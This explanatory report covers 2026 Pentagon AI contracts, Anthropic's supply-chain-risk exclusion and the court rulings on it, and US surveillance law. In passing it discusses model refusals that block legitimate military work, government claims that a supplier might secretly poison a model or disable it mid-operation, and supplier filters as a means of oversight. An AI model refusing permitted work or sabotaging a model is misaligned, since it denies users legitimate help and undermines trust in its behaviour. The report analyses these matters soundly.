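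OpenAI puts more weight on its technical arrangements than on the wording. It provides the model only through the cloud and keeps control of its "safety stack", the filters and other protections around the model. It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. It also has security-cleared engineers working with the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". If this works as described, OpenAI has much more control than Anthropic had, because it can update a filter without replacing the model. The company hasn't explained whether its staff can read individual prompts or stop a particular request. Cleared staff who saw something troubling also couldn't discuss the classified details in public.

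The cloud-only rule should keep the model off a drone's onboard computer, where OpenAI argues fully autonomous weapons would need it. That argument is reasonable for drones that must keep working when an enemy jams their communications. But a model in a distant data centre can still help choose a target and send its answer over a network, so the rule doesn't determine how much of the decision a person makes.

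### Google and xAI

Google extended its own Pentagon agreement to classified networks in late April 2026. The details are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, but reporters have obtained some of the wording. The Next Web quotes the clause on surveillance and weapons, and Tom's Hardware describes the one on safety filters. They compare with OpenAI's terms as follows:

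| Matter | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | "shall not be intentionally used" for it | "should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where existing rules require human control | "should not be used for" them, or for target selection, without the same oversight |
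| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google must help change them at the government's request |

Google's clause mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published text does not, but it looks weaker in other respects. It uses "should", which reads more like advice than "shall", the word lawyers usually use to create a duty. The phrase about human oversight may also apply to both halves of the sentence, in which case Google's terms would allow mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human supervision. The clause does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Engadget reported, citing an anonymous source, that the contract gives Google no veto over how the government uses its models.

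A Google spokesperson said the company still supported the "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without suitable supervision by people. Critics cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) replied that both Google's and OpenAI's commitments rest on contract language that isn't legally binding. That seems a reasonable reading of Google's "should not". It is too sweeping for OpenAI's amendment, which uses "shall", although the amendment's many qualifications may make it difficult to enforce.

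Much less is known about xAI's deal. The company has given the Pentagon broad access to Grok on classified networks, but neither side has published the terms. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes the language in Google's deal as similar to that in the March deals with OpenAI and xAI. If OpenAI's deal has a similar clause on changing filters, that clause is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its own filters.

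### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a document that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). The clause appeared in P00003, an update to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

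The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, signed contracts, not drafts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the released version was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, then called the outlet's reporters and suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the actual contract.

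OpenAI's denial was firmer. Evans said the company "has never agreed" to such language, that the document seemed to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon had removed the clause after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft.

OpenAI's account could well be true. Negotiators often keep the same number on successive drafts, so the P00003 that both sides signed may have differed from the one The Intercept received. A government office could also have included the wrong file in a large release. Still, the lawyer's first answer supported The Intercept's reading, and nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for the clause. The government could settle the question by releasing the same page of the final version.

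### When a refusal does harm

The Pentagon had a real problem to solve, because a model's restrictions can block legitimate work. A military doctor treating casualties of a suspected nerve agent might ask a model how the agent affects the body and how much antidote to give. If the model misclassified this as a question about making weapons, a patient could die. After an open refusal, the doctor would at least know to look elsewhere, but might not notice that a vague answer had left out the important part. The appeals court's majority noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and treated this as support for the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic.

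When the supplier can't see the military's network, the model's trained refusals may be the only restriction that can block a request as it is made, since a contract can't. They apply to an officer acting without authority and to a thief with a stolen password. A sizable illegal project used to need quite a few clerks and analysts, any of whom might have objected. If a model does their work and has no tendency to refuse, that obstacle largely disappears.

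A low refusal rate is therefore a poor goal by itself, because the rate falls whether the model starts answering the doctor or helping the thief. It is also unclear what rate would count as "minimal" and which requests it would cover. The Pentagon and a supplier could instead agree on two sets of test prompts, legitimate military tasks that the model should carry out and requests that it should decline, and measure its performance on both. These tests would not solve the problem of the phone locations, where the same request can be lawful or unlawful depending on whose phones they are. For those cases, the military needs controls on who can access the data, whatever the model does.

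### The right to change the model

A customer that wants fewer refusals can ask the supplier to retrain the model or obtain the right to retrain it itself. Such rights mattered to the Pentagon long before it bought AI models. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 audit which found that the Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data for equipment including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, and that this limited their plans for maintaining it. Licences usually cover what the military needs to operate and maintain a system, but not what it needs to upgrade it. If only the original manufacturer may do upgrades, the Pentagon can't invite competing bids for them, a problem that buyers call vendor lock.

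In August 2025 the Pentagon gave its contracting officers a guide to negotiating these rights for AI systems. Within five months it was in a dispute with Anthropic, and Trope argues that the Pentagon's threats against the company turned a coherent strategy into a conflicted one. The older rules fit language models badly. A drawing of an aircraft part lets another firm make that part, but a model's weights are nearly the entire product, so suppliers guard them closely. With a right to modify the model, the military can also remove a supplier's restrictions without changing the usage policy. It could retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests and describe the work as maintenance.

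A supplier that objects may not be free to stop work. Trope explains that standard defence contracts generally require a company to keep working while a dispute is resolved, which commercial contracts seldom do. Stopping could put the company in breach and damage the performance record that officials consult before awarding new work. Google probably had no right to cancel during the Project Maven protests, and it waited for the contract to expire. OpenAI's agreement is a prototype "other transaction", so it contains a similar requirement only if the two sides wrote one in. OpenAI says it could terminate after a breach, but it hasn't published the clause that would show how quickly.

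With an open-weight model, such as the Nvidia Nemotron models the Pentagon now uses, the military can hold the weights and retrain them on its own computers. The supplier may attach licence terms, but it has no practical way to see what the military changes.

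## What happened when Anthropic refused to allow any lawful use?

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had punished the company unlawfully, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second exclusion, which Hegseth had ordered under a different statute in the same week as the first. Both rulings stand, so civilian agencies may buy Claude while the Pentagon keeps it out of defence contracts.

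### From a contract clause to a blacklist

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, according to the undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a system picks a target and launches a strike by itself.

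Over the winter Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. He argued that Claude could not yet run such weapons reliably, and that using it for mass surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The company also argued that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that would remain even if better test results resolved the concern about reliability.

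On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appeared in his AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Such a clause lets the military use a model in any way the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. The order also made a compromise with Anthropic awkward, because an exception would now break a department-wide rule.

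Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave this account, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. This second threat was hard to reconcile with the first, which treated Claude as too dangerous to keep.

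Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this would have barred those businesses from buying Claude subscriptions even for work unrelated to the military.

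Agencies with no part in the dispute immediately began dropping Anthropic. The Federal Housing Finance Agency ended its use of Claude, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

The formal paperwork came after Hegseth's post. Michael completed a four-page risk memo one business day later, on Monday 2 March. He wrote that during the talks Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael also sent Amodei revised contract language, commenting, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The San Francisco court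 dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

### Could any of these measures force a change to the model?

Ending the contract would have let the Pentagon stop working with Anthropic, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do. The direct cost to Anthropic would probably have been modest, because its 2025 agreement had opened with little money committed. The government later told the court that ordinary contracting powers were not enough, because Claude could still reach the military through other companies' products. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, replied that existing rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has barred. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, and an ordinary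 Claude licence might well count as one, so the government's argument was stronger than she acknowledged.

A supply chain risk designation closes that route, but it does not let officials force a company to retrain its models. It puts pressure on the company by threatening its revenue and reputation. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. A company under that much pressure might change its contract or its model, and its competitors could take its treatment as a warning.

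Of the three, only the Defense Production Act might have compelled Anthropic to act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and it lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Hegseth never invoked it against Anthropic, so no court has decided how far it reaches in such a case.

Much would have depended on what he ordered. He could have demanded the existing Claude Gov without the two contractual limits, which would have required no engineering and left every trained refusal in place, or a new version that refused less. The first looks more like an ordinary order for an existing product. However, the Commerce Department's rules under the act let a company turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The same rules let a company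 reject orders for things it does not supply, which seems to include a model that nobody has trained yet. The government might still have won, since judges are reluctant to obstruct the president on defence matters, but forcing Anthropic to retrain a model would have been a much bigger step than forcing it to deliver an existing one.

### The San Francisco case

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's post and a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a statute Congress wrote in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military computer systems.

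Lin blocked all three on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, which holds until the court decides the case. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). The government then removed the labels and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But Lin had not required the Pentagon to keep Claude, and the Pentagon went ahead with its move to other suppliers.

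On 27 August the judge gave her final ruling. Both sides had asked her to decide without a trial because they agreed on most of the facts, and she found for Anthropic on nearly everything.

On free speech, Lin had to decide whether the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term or because the company criticised the government in public. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin didn't believe them. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody had recorded any concern about supply chain risk until the argument reached the newspapers. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press"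 in his memo as a reason for the higher risk.

The meeting of 24 February supports the government more than Lin acknowledged. Hegseth's threat there depended on the clause, and he did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews. But a dispute over a clause explains only why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, not why the government would ban the boot supplier's subscription or give an order to the housing finance agency. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

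Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond before the state takes away certain interests. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Given a chance to respond, Anthropic could have quickly explained that it had no technical means of doing so. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one, dated 24 March. By the summer the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude.

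That change undermined the original demand. Lin pointed out that if the danger was a hidden alteration to a later model, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing the clause on 27 February.

Her third ground was the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside official decisions that exceed an agency's powers or lack proper reasons. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid all commercial dealings with Anthropic. For the designation, § 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth sent them six identical letters that did not discuss any such measures. Pentagon regulations also call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it instead.

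The government's later conduct did not help its case. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin thought this cooperation was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers because it had not shown clearly enough which limit he broke, but it still got the remedy it wanted. According to Gellis and Masnick's *supply chain risk*, Judge Lin set aside the Pentagon's action and issued a permanent injunction. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by normal means.

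### The Washington case

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that this was a separate authority from the one before Lin. The differences between the two matter a good deal:

| Matter | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
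| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute sets other safeguards, such as notice to Congress | Required beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Who reviewed it | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, which alone may do so |
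| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |

Three D.C. Circuit judges, Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson, heard the case. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, but agreed to hear it quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk, against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

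At the oral argument on 19 May, Katsas said he was still concerned "that the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks are true of every large language model, including those the Pentagon bought to replace Claude. The government had accepted in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other such models. So the case against Anthropic in particular had to rest on how the company might behave.

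In their opinion for the D.C. Circuit, Katsas and Rao found sufficient grounds for the Pentagon's uncertainty about whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". They cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way.

Lin had examined what appears to be the same operation and described much less serious conduct by Anthropic. In her account, an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude. The record did not establish whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the operation's legality, and the company did nothing to stop the use. Before any of the measures were taken, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. An officer planning a mission might reasonably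 dislike even that much uncertainty, but what Lin described falls well short of interference.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. They accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw no causal link between the speech and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes their reasoning at length. The Pentagon kept buying from Anthropic even though it had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on military AI. It acted only after he turned down the clause. The majority thought rhetoric such as Hegseth's insults seldom helps a court decide whether an official acted lawfully.

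Their timeline is persuasive about what triggered the exclusion, but less so as proof that speech played no part, because Michael's memo listed the company's statements to the press as a reason for the higher risk. Unlike the majority, Lin also considered the designation together with Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, which are far harder to explain as a contract dispute.

The majority held that the Pentagon had met due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then giving it a fair chance to object. Anthropic received a letter on 4 March but did not see a determination dated 3 March until 19 March. The statute allows late notice only for an urgent national security interest. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could hardly call the matter urgent while requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A military that depends on a product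 may need time to replace it even if it thinks the product is dangerous, so the continued supply doesn't disprove the urgency. But it does make it harder to see why the Pentagon could not wait a week for a reply.

### Can an open restriction be "manipulation"?

Section 4713, as quoted by the D.C. Circuit, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a covered product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product at any stage from design to retirement. The person's purpose must be to spy on, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product's use or the information on it.

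Sabotage ordinarily means deliberate damage, usually done in secret, and a contract term that Anthropic announced and argued about for months is neither damaging nor secret. Anthropic also had no way to extract data from classified networks. The phrase about unwanted functions fits better, because Claude declining an officer's request is certainly a function the officer doesn't want. But Congress included the word "maliciously", and Henderson said at the oral argument that she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to JBizNews' *Appeals Court Judge Slams Pentagon’s Anthropic Blacklisting as ‘Spectacular Overreach’*.

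The remaining phrase is "otherwise manipulate". In its broadest sense, to manipulate something is to handle or control it. On that reading, a supplier that trains a model to decline certain tasks has manipulated its design so as to deny a use, even if it did so openly. The 2018 wording gives this reading some support because it omits the narrower terms "adversary" and "subvert", which Congress had used in the older statute.

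There are good reasons to read the word more narrowly. Lawyers generally interpret a broad term at the end of a list in light of the terms before it, which here describe hostile acts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own statements about the law point to different threats. The broad reading also covers far too much. OpenAI says it keeps full control over the filters around its models, so it too designs its product to deny some uses. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), from a trade association of computer and communications companies, objects that the ruling widens the range of activities covered and leaves contractors uncertain.

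The two limits in dispute were only contract terms and did not change the software. Refusals can be trained into the model itself, but the Pentagon could reject any version that refused too much.

The government's better argument is that Congress, by using the word "may", wrote about risk, so the Pentagon did not have to prove that Anthropic had tampered with anything. It could therefore rely on the fear that the company might build its objections into a later model. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side, goes further in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk to operations even without any intent to sabotage.

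That is a sensible reason to buy from someone else but a weaker reason to use this statute, because Congress did not give the Pentagon power over every supplier that might prove unreliable. An openly declared restriction fits the definition only on the very broad reading of "manipulate". Otherwise, the restriction can serve only as evidence that the company might do something hidden later, but this company stated its objections and offered to help its customer leave.

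Henderson dissented. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote Reason's account, reports that she concluded the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she had no need to decide the free speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in its entry on the D.C. Circuit case, writes that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. This is probably an error for "did not", because she was dissenting from a ruling that Anthropic did fall within it, and in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

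### Why both rulings stand, and what the Pentagon can still bar

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under § 4713, so Lin could not review that designation. The D.C. Circuit had no power over her case, because appeals from San Francisco go to the Ninth Circuit. Anthropic argued in Washington that Lin's findings should carry weight there, and the government urged the judges to reject this argument (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight*). The two courts disagree about why Hegseth acted, and only the Supreme Court could settle that question for both.

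On 3 September, a week after Lin's final ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right, because the § 4713 designation had never stopped applying, though his statement looked like defiance at the time.

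Under it, the Pentagon can refuse to contract with Anthropic and can bar its contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Trump's order to the civilian agencies and Hegseth's wider boycott have no force while Lin's ruling stands. A defence contractor can therefore use Claude for its commercial customers, and an agency such as the Treasury can buy Claude again or choose another product for ordinary reasons.

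Some cases in between are unclear, such as a programmer at a defence contractor using a normal Claude subscription to write code for a military system. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told Lin that the § 3252 designation would not prohibit this, but that the Pentagon could still forbid it by other means. Lin has since struck down that designation, and the lawyers' assurance does not settle what the surviving one covers.

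### The requests still before the courts

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which a three-judge panel had decided. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also warns that American companies will risk punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

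By 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018, a small sample, in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. If the judges agree to rehear the case, they will normally cancel the panel's judgment first, but that alone would not lift the designation, which applied throughout the original case.

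The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government would ordinarily have 60 days from the final judgment to appeal her August ruling as well, but whether it has done so is unconfirmed.

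## What surveillance would be lawful, and what does AI change about it?

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because it would not accept "any lawful use" of Claude. That phrase covers a good deal of surveillance. US law stops officials from tapping an American's phone at will, but military intelligence agencies have bought the location histories of Americans' phones from data brokers without a warrant, and the law places few limits on how they analyse records they already hold. This used to matter less because no agency had enough staff to read everything, but language models can now do much of that reading.

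Six sets of rules matter most, and each leaves something open:

| Rule | One thing it forbids | One thing it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Wiretapping a suspect's calls without a warrant | Getting a customer's records from a bank without one |
| *Carpenter* and later cases | Police demanding a phone's location history without a warrant, except in emergencies | Location tracking for national security |
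| Section 702 | Targeting an American, or anyone inside the United States | Searching the collected messages for an American's name |
| Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon rules | Collecting information on Americans solely to monitor protected speech | Keeping Americans' data caught in bulk collection abroad |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Using soldiers to make ordinary arrests | Passing on evidence that the military comes across |
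| Stored Communications Act | Making an email provider hand over messages without legal process | Buying personal data from a broker |

### What police may demand from a company

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars "unreasonable searches and seizures". Since 1967, judges have asked whether officials intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy, so a wiretap counts as a search even if nobody enters a building. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only if there is a fair probability that police will find evidence in the place they describe.

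In the 1970s the Supreme Court made a large exception to Fourth Amendment protection, now called the third-party doctrine. In United States v. Miller (1976), it held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by his bank, because he had given the bank the information and so took the risk that the bank would pass it on. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a caller dials. The doctrine exposed fairly little about most people at the time, but forty years later companies held records of almost everything a person did with a phone.

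In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the justices refused to extend the doctrine to phone location records. Police investigating a string of shop robberies had demanded seven days of records showing which masts Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to, and those records logged his location about 101 times a day. The majority reasoned partly that following someone for a week used to be so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording all their movements. With the phone company's records, an officer could easily reconstruct anyone's week after the fact. The justices left open whether the doctrine might still apply to less than seven days of records, and they did not consider collection for national security.

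In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining even two hours of a person's phone location data counts as a search. After a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to search its location records for phones near the building. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users, then data covering a longer period for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data was too little, but the majority reasoned that an officer who can pick any two hours from a database of everyone's movements has a "virtual panopticon". The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

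In both cases the police had used legal compulsion. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* says *Chatrie* "tells us nothing" about whether the government may buy similar data. The opinion gives some support to both sides. The majority wrote that people who do ordinary things on a phone are not sharing private information that can be "freely passed on to the government", which is hard to reconcile with letting a company sell it to an agency. But the majority also described the intrusion as happening when police "demand" the data, which may leave out purchases. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, describes the case as a "slow death" of the third-party doctrine, though bank records and dialled numbers remain outside the Fourth Amendment's protection.

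### Collecting foreigners' messages from American companies

For foreign intelligence, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to show a special court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which let agencies target foreigners abroad through US phone, email and cloud companies without a separate order for each person. The court instead approves the whole programme's procedures once a year. The government estimates that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

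When an American emails one of those targets, the government also collects the American's side of the conversation. Officials call this incidental collection. The FBI and other agencies can search the stored messages for that American's name or number without a warrant. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the real number may be much higher because the FBI did not track all of its searches.

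Defenders of the programme say these searches need no warrant because the government already holds the messages lawfully. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares them to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania likens the complaint that they are "warrantless" to complaining about an unlicensed microwave oven. The tax comparison is weaker than it looks, because a taxpayer knowingly sends the return to the government, while someone writing to a cousin in Beirut doesn't knowingly send the government anything. Still, *Section 702* notes that the FISA court has so far sided with the defenders, declining four times to treat such a search as a separate Fourth Amendment event.

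Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. Existing orders stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly approved a one-year order in March. The Brennan Center calculates that the order runs until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order for each target.

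Supporters want to renew the law before then. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has argued for renewing it before the new Congress sits, because "a very different 702" would emerge afterwards (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Ball wrote on 9 December that congressional leaders were preparing to include a renewal of at least 18 months in a large year-end bill (Ball, 2026, *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance*).

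Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, had also asked the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap without action by Congress.

### Collection abroad and the Pentagon's own rules

A president can do this to some extent because much foreign intelligence work already rests on an executive order. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers a wide range of collection outside the United States that no court approves in advance. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describe its reach in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a filing in Anthropic's Washington case. They cite press reports from 2013 and 2014 that the NSA was collecting nearly five billion phone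 location records and almost 200 million text messages a day. These figures are old. The collection includes Americans' data because an email between two people in Ohio may pass through, or be stored on, a server in another country.

The Pentagon's intelligence agencies follow DoD Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016. It forbids collecting information about US persons solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as attending a protest. However, staff may deliberately collect "publicly available" information about US persons if they reasonably believe it is necessary for one of the department's functions. This includes information that the public can get "by subscription or purchase". A data broker's file on the movements of a million phones can therefore count as publicly available, even though hardly any of the phones' owners know it is for sale.

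Some of the limits in these rules also depend on whether an agency collected the information "intentionally." ACLU and CDT suspect that an agency that buys a worldwide dataset may not consider the information about Americans in it to be intentionally collected. If so, those limits would never apply.

### Soldiers and police

Congress passed the Posse Comitatus Act in 1878 to keep the army out of ordinary policing. It now also covers the other main services. The act forbids using troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, so soldiers can't normally arrest people or search homes for the local police. The best-known exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against serious unrest.

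Another statute, which matters more for data, says the military may give civilian police information about possible crimes that it comes across in its normal training or operations. An analyst who finds evidence of a drug deal while looking for a foreign agent can pass it on. This is sensible when analysts come across very little such evidence, but a model reading every record in a large dataset would come across far more.

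### Buying the data

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before forcing communications providers to hand over many kinds of data. It does not mention data brokers, which barely existed when Congress wrote it. Brokers deal in commercially available information, which is personal data that anyone can buy. They gather it from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records and sell it to advertisers, landlords and governments.

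Several parts of the Pentagon buy phone location data. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been doing so for two and a half years, and that the data included phones in the United States. It keeps the American data in a separate database, which analysts can search with internal approval. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, list the phones inside it and see where else any of them has been. A company called X-Mode paid app developers to include its tracking code and sold the data it collected to military customers. The apps included a weather service, a Muslim prayer app and a dating app.

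The NSA, the DIA, US Cyber Command and two military investigative agencies have also bought "netflow" records, which can reveal what people look at online.

The agencies have explained why they think buying the data is legal. The DIA called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that did not address purchases or national security. In 2022, a panel for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies, set out other possible arguments, including that intelligence work has special needs and that the seller of the data can consent to the sale. All these positions predate *Chatrie*, which makes it harder to describe protection for location data as narrow, but for now the agencies can still make the argument about purchases.

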